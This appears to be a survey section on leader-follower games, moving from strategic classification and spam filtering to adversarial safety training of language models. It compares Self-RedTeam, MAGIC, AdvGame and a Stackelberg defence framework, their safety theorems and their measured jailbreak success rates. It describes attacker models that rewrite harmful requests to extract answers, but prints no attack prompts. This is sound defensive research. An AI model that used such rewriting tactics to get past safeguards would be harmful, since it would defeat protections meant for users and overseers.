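Recent work shows that updating quickly can also harm the side making the decisions. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) models banks that can set a moderate or strict loan threshold. Good applicants can apply as they are or pay to strengthen their applications, while bad applicants can fake their data or pay more to improve their finances. Strategies spread when they earn more than average, and the banks can change faster or more slowly than the applicants.

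Suppose 85% of applicants are good, a repaid loan earns the bank 10 and a default loses it 50. The basic model then has two stable outcomes. In the first, banks are strict, good applicants pay to strengthen their applications, and a bank earns $0.85 \times 10 = 8.5$ per applicant. In the second, banks are moderate and all the bad applicants get loans by faking, so a bank earns only $8.5 - 0.15 \times 50 = 1$. Couto and colleagues find that faster retraining can lead to the second outcome, probably because fast banks relax their thresholds before most good applicants have strengthened their applications, and these applicants then never need to.

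The model can also cycle if strict banks tell rejected applicants how to qualify. When most banks are moderate, bad applicants fake their qualifications. Banks become stricter in response, and bad applicants then start to improve their finances. But strict banks turn away good applicants who haven't changed anything, so banks relax their standards again.

Retraining works better when both sides want accurate decisions, which is not the case in spam filtering. *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (Saig and Rosenfeld, 2025) studies groups of users that grow when a classifier serves them well. If repeated retraining reaches a stable outcome, accuracy has improved, but only one group remains.

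A decision-maker can also keep making mistakes when the other side is learning. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* considers people who learn how to respond but keep making occasional poor choices. The decision-maker may then make an unlimited number of mistakes, even if some classifier would make none against people who respond perfectly.

A forward-looking follower might mislead the leader while the leader experiments. A well-known result about pricing suggests that a leader can't learn effectively from such a follower. But *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) finds that, on average over the possible cases, a leader who doesn't know the follower's type can still gain by learning. This gives some support for providers experimenting with their spam filters, though the result is not about spam.

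### Reading the order from data

A provider can find out who leads by recording the date of every filter change and every clear change in the spam, then measuring how soon each side reacts to the other.

| After a filter change, the spam | After a change in the spam, the filter | Likely order |
|---|---|---|
| Changes within days | Stays the same for months | Provider leads |
| Stays the same for weeks | Changes within hours | Spammer leads |
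| Changes within days | Changes within days | Neither leads |
| Shows no reaction | Shows no reaction | Neither responds to the other |

Reaction time matters more than the number of updates. A provider that retrains every hour on month-old labels still reacts slowly to new spam, and a spammer who shuffles words at random in every message isn't reacting to the filter at all. The provider should deploy new filters to some accounts before others to help tell whether spammers are reacting to them, because spam can also change for unrelated reasons soon after an update.

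The slower side's behavior can also indicate whether it anticipates the other side's reaction. In the game with two filters, a slow spammer who alternates between plain and disguised spam is responding to the last filter they saw. A spammer who keeps sending plain spam while the narrow filter is running may have learned that the provider will react.

In *No Convergence in Learned Eavesdropping-Detection Dynamics for BB84 Quantum Key Distribution*, Bagunu (2026) simulated an eavesdropper on a channel where interception causes errors, and a detector that chooses the error rate at which to stop transmission. In each of 20 rounds, Bagunu trained each side against a frozen version of the other. At a medium level of background noise, the detection rate had a standard deviation of about 17 to 28 percentage points in both the first ten and the last ten rounds. The contest was therefore not settling,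 but large swings don't prove that the two sides are reacting to each other.

Bagunu then trained five new eavesdroppers against the same frozen detector. Across the settings tested, their detection rates had standard deviations of 8 to 39 points, about as large as the swings between rounds. Much of what looked like an arms race could have been randomness in training. A provider can run the same check by retraining its own filter several times on the same mail.

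Another test is whether high values tend to follow low ones. The lag-one autocorrelation measures this, and is close to −1 if values alternate regularly and close to 0 if they are independent. At medium noise, Bagunu found average autocorrelations between −0.27 and −0.33, significantly below the −0.05 expected by chance, which suggests that the two sides were partly reacting to each other. At low noise, the autocorrelations were consistent with chance.

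These averages came from five runs of 20 rounds each. A provider has only one history. With 20 rounds, the standard error is about 0.22, which is too large to distinguish −0.3 from chance. The provider would need about 50 rounds, or more than four years of monthly updates.

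## Choosing the order of moves when a language model is trained against an attacker

A developer can teach a language model to refuse harmful requests by training it against a second model, the *attacker*, which rewrites such requests to get them answered. The attacker is the adversary in this game, and the first model, the *defender*, takes the place of the classifier, though it has to write a reply as well as decide whether to help. The defender can fail by answering a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one. Some recent papers describe the game as simultaneous, others as led by the attacker, and others as led by the defender.

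### What counts as a move

Who moves first in a conversation between an attacker and a deployed language model depends on what counts as a move. If a move is a single message, the attacker goes first, because it writes a prompt and the defender replies to it. But a move can also be a whole *policy*, meaning the probability of every reply to every possible prompt. In that case the defender goes first, because the developer commits to a policy by releasing the model, and attackers can then test it.

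A move can also be a choice of budget. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026), the defender decides how much to spend on finding and repairing weaknesses, and the attacker then decides how hard to search for them.

In a zero-sum game, it may not matter whether moves are messages or policies. Let $r(x, y)$ be the defender's reward for giving the reply $y$ to the prompt $x$. If the defender can choose its reply to each prompt separately, then

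$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_x\, r(x, \pi(x)) \;=\; \min_x\,\max_y\, r(x, y).$$

On the left, the defender commits to a policy $\pi$ and the attacker picks the worst prompt for it. On the right, the attacker sends a prompt and the defender picks the best reply. The two sides are equal because a policy can contain the best reply to every prompt. A real model's replies can't be set separately, since the same weights produce all of them, and training it to refuse one request can make it refuse similar harmless ones. The defender can then do worse by committing first, as it can in the adversarial training of classifiers.

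If the game is not zero-sum, committing to a policy can help the defender. Suppose the attacker can send an ambiguous request or a clear one. Answering the ambiguous request earns the defender 1 and the attacker 3, while refusing it earns both 0. Answering the clear request earns the defender 2 and the attacker 1. In the subgame-perfect equilibrium, where every reply must be optimal once the prompt has arrived, the defender answers the ambiguous request, so the attacker sends it and the defender gets 1. If the developer instead releases a model that always refuses ambiguous requests, the attacker sends the clear one and the defender gets 2. The threat to refuse is credible because a deployed model doesn't reconsider its policy during a conversation.

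### Four versions of the game

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender under different instructions. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request, the defender replies, and a separate judge model scores the result. The attacker wins if the defender helps with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one.

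In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) train two separate models in turn, holding one fixed while the other learns. They describe Self-RedTeam as a simultaneous game and their own as sequential. But the defender in Self-RedTeam also sees the prompt before replying, and Liu and colleagues state that the attacker moves first in each round. The two games therefore differ in the kind of equilibrium each paper analyses, not in the order of messages.

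AdvGame, from Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues' *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2026), also has two separate models but trains them at the same time, in a game that is not zero-sum. They object that in a zero-sum game the attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a useful answer nor a good refusal. They reward the attacker for getting a helpful answer to a harmful request or a refusal of a harmless one, so gibberish earns neither side anything.

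In *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025), the defender leads each round with a reply, and the attacker follows with another prompt. The defender leads only because Han and Zhu count each round from the reply. The game opens with a query from the attacker, so the messages alternate as they would in a longer conversation under the other models.

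| | Players | Payoffs | Order within a round | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | One model in both roles | Zero-sum, with extra rewards for format and for keeping the request's intent | Prompt, then reply | Nash equilibrium |
| MAGIC | Two models, trained in turn | Zero-sum, with an extra format reward for the attacker | Prompt, then reply | Subgame-perfect equilibrium |
| AdvGame | Two models, trained together | Not zero-sum | Prompt, then reply | Nash equilibrium |
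| Defender-led framework | An attacker and a defended model, with no training | Attacker gets 1 and defender −1 for a harmful reply, otherwise both get 0 | Reply, then next prompt | Subgame-perfect Stackelberg equilibrium |

The payoffs in the last row don't reward the defender for being useful, so refusing every prompt is an optimal strategy. A developer therefore can't use the equilibrium to decide how much the model should refuse.

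### Two safety theorems

Liu and colleagues and Wen and colleagues each prove that the defender is safe at equilibrium. Both call a reply unsafe if its reward is negative, and both assume that the defender always has a safe fallback, such as refusing, with a reward of at least 0. If $\pi^*$ is the defender's equilibrium policy, the results are:

| Equilibrium | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| Nash, zero-sum game | For every prompt $x$, the average reward over the defender's replies is at least 0: $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x, y)] \ge 0$ |
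| Subgame-perfect | For every prompt $x$ and every reply $y$ that the defender might give, $r(x, y) \ge 0$ |

(Liu and colleagues' proof treats the defender's reply to each prompt as a single response. The version with an average is Wen and colleagues' restatement for a defender that randomises.)

The Nash proof works by contradiction. Suppose the defender's average reward for some prompt is negative. The attacker could send that prompt every time, so at equilibrium the defender's overall reward must be at least as low, and therefore negative. But the defender could get at least 0 by refusing everything, so it would do better by switching, and the two policies can't be an equilibrium. The argument needs a zero-sum game, because otherwise the attacker might not gain from sending the prompt that gives the defender its lowest reward.

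In the subgame-perfect proof, the defender's policy has to be optimal for each prompt, so it can't give any probability to a reply that is worse than the best one. The best reply is at least as good as refusing, so every reply the defender might give has a reward of at least 0. This argument doesn't depend on what the attacker wants.

A Nash equilibrium and a subgame perfect equilibrium can differ only in the defender's replies to prompts that the attacker never sends. Suppose the best reply to prompt A is a refusal, worth 0 to the defender. For prompt B, a safe and helpful answer is worth 1 and a harmful one −1. The attacker always sends A. The defender refuses A, and would answer B helpfully 90% of the time and harmfully 10% of the time. This is a Nash equilibrium because neither side gains by changing its strategy. Switching to B would raise the defender's average payoff from 0 to 0.8,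 which is worse for the attacker, and the defender loses nothing from its harmful answers to B because B is never sent. The equilibrium isn't subgame perfect, because if B were sent, the defender would do better by always answering helpfully.

With the rewards that Wen and colleagues use, even this difference disappears. The defender gets 1 for a safe reply and −1 for an unsafe one, plus 0.5 if it correctly chooses whether to refuse or answer and minus 0.5 if it doesn't. The best reply to any request, harmful or harmless, is therefore worth 1.5. If the defender can tell the two kinds of request apart, the zero-sum game is worth 1.5 to it at any Nash equilibrium. If its average reward on any prompt were lower, the attacker would send that prompt. The defender must therefore average 1.5 on every prompt, which requires every reply it might give to be optimal.

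### Does the stronger guarantee survive training?

A language model normally samples each word from a distribution that gives every word some probability, so harmful replies also have some probability. The subgame-perfect guarantee, which allows no unsafe replies, can therefore hold only approximately. Developers can make the model always choose the most likely word, as Liu et al. and Wen et al. do in their main safety tests. But the model then has only one reply to each prompt, so the average reward is the reward of that reply and the two guarantees are the same.

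The defender also learns directly only from the prompts the attacker writes. Under Wen and colleagues' rewards, answering a harmful request instead of refusing it lowers the defender's reward by 3 points. Suppose training brings the defender's average reward to within 0.01 of the maximum. If one harmful prompt makes up 10% of the attacker's output, the defender can answer it harmfully at most about 3% of the time. If the prompt makes up only 0.1%, the defender could answer it harmfully every time and its average reward could still be within 0.01 of the maximum.

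If the attacker searched thoroughly, there would again be a limit on how often the defender answers harmful requests. If no other prompt could lower the defender's average by more than another 0.01, the defender would answer any harmful request less than 0.7% of the time. The guarantee therefore depends more on how well the attacker searches than on which equilibrium the developer has in mind.

The trained attackers fall well short of this. In MAGIC, the attacker got harmful replies from its own defender on 9% of 600 requests, slightly less than an untrained model's 10.5%. Five other automated attack methods succeeded against the same defender 30% of the time on average, though on a different set of requests. Liu and colleagues report that their defender's rate of harmless replies stabilised near 100% during training, yet their five finished models still gave harmful replies to 21% to 54%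 of the disguised requests in the WildJailbreak benchmark. They note that their theorem describes an equilibrium but does not guarantee that training will reach one.

Training the attacker against a defender that adapts may help it explore a wider range of tactics. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, one tactic accounted for 86% of its prompts, but when both sides learned, no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

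Penalising the attacker for moving away from its original behaviour also keeps its prompts varied. AdvGame penalises both models in this way. At equilibrium, the attacker still sends every prompt its original version might have written, so the defender can't neglect any of them. Paulus and colleagues show that the defender's problem splits into a separate problem for each prompt, and that the game has a unique Nash equilibrium. The defender's equilibrium policy is therefore optimal for every prompt.

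The same penalty keeps harmful replies possible, because the defender's equilibrium policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{R(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, $R$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the size of the penalty. In the experiments $\beta = 0.1$, so a safe reply with a reward 1 higher than a harmful one gains on it by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A model that originally gave the harmful reply a third of the time would then give it about once in 44,000 times. Wen and colleagues set this penalty to zero, so nothing in their game stops the attacker from abandoning some prompts altogether.

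Majumdar and Chavan approach the problem without assuming an equilibrium. Suppose there are $N$ possible attacks, each unrepaired attack has at least a probability $\epsilon$ of being found in each round, every attack found is repaired, and no repair is ever lost. The defender has then covered all of them with probability at least $1 - \delta$ after

$$\frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{\epsilon}$$

rounds, rounded up. With 10,000 attacks and a 1% chance of finding each one, 1,382 rounds are enough for 99% confidence. But further training can undo earlier repairs, and longer conversations keep making new attacks possible. If the set of attacks grows without limit, the defender can eventually cover each one and still have some uncovered at every moment.

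### What the experiments found

The three training papers all tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The table shows how often it gave harmful replies to disguised harmful requests from three benchmarks, and how often it answered harmless requests written to look suspicious.

| Tested by | Training | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
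| Liu and colleagues | Original model | 30.3% | 86.4% | 27.8% | 99.2% |
| | Self-RedTeam | 17.9% | 48.9% | 16.1% | 97.9% |
| Wen and colleagues | Original model | 36.5% | 70.1% | 36.3% | 99.2% |
| | Self-RedTeam | 25.5% | 44.2% | 23.7% | 98.0% |
| | MAGIC | 2.3% | 19.8% | 5.5% | 96.8% |
| Paulus and colleagues | Original model | 38.6% | 69.6% | 31.6% | 100% |
| | Self-RedTeam | 22.0% | 41.1% | 16.8% | 98.4% |
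| | AdvGame | 1.2% | 8.5% | 4.7% | 94.4% |

The papers used different judges, which probably explains much of the variation in the original model's scores, so only comparisons within a paper are reliable. Wen and colleagues' comparison also favours MAGIC, because the judge in these tests had also supplied MAGIC's training rewards. When they ran the five automated attacks on each model with GPT-4o as the judge, the average success rate was 55% for the original model, 38% for Self-RedTeam and 30% for MAGIC. In multi-turn conversations, at least one of ten attempts still succeeded for 85% of harmful requests against MAGIC, 90% against Self-RedTeam and 95% against the original model.

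Han and Zhu's system simulates an attacker's next prompts and blocks any prompt that closely resembles one known to produce a harmful reply. They didn't train a model. Over 100 queries to each of four models, the system reduced the average number of successful attacks from 29 to 12 for a simple attacker and from 37 to 22 for one that concentrated on promising lines of attack. They compared the system only with no such defence and didn't measure how many harmless requests it blocked.

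### Does the order of moves explain the differences?

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the order of moves. MAGIC and Self-RedTeam use the same order of messages, but they differ in whether the two roles share weights, how the attacker is prepared, the reward judge, the learning algorithm and whether drift from the original model is penalised. MAGIC's better scores are therefore not evidence that aiming for a subgame-perfect equilibrium works better than aiming for a Nash equilibrium.

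Paulus and colleagues show how much such choices can matter even when the order of moves stays the same. Their judge normally compares two replies. When it scored each reply separately, the rate of harmful replies on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5% to 30.8%. They also normally generate training messages with a running average of recent versions of each model. When they used only the latest version, the rate rose to 49.5%, higher than Self-RedTeam's 41.1%.

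All three papers also tested what happens when the attacker stops learning. In AdvGame, the rate on WildJailbreak doubled to 16.6%. Using a 14-billion-parameter model, Liu and colleagues found a rate of 37% for Self-RedTeam and 51% for training on a fixed set of prompts. In MAGIC, freezing the attacker lowered the rate from 19.8% to 12.7%, but the defender then answered only 81% of the harmless requests in another benchmark, compared with 94.5% for the full method. These tests show the effect of an adapting attacker, not the effect of who moves first.

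A developer can vary which model commits to its policy first, but not the order of messages, because a reply needs a prompt. MAGIC trains each side for 15 steps at a time, so each model responds to the other's latest version and neither leads. An experiment could let the attacker make many updates for each one by the defender, then do the reverse, with everything else fixed. The model updated less often would become the leader if it learned from rewards measured after the other had adapted, as in the work of Zrnic and colleagues.

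The closest evidence comes from testing the same defender before and after attackers can respond to it. AdvGame's defender gave harmful replies to 4.7% of HarmBench's prewritten prompts, which were written without access to that model. When Paulus and colleagues ran three automated attack methods directly against the finished model, the attacks succeeded for 7% to 25% of requests. Self-RedTeam's rate rose from 16.8% to between 23% and 40%. Part of each increase may come from the change in attack methods, since the prewritten prompts came from a different mix.
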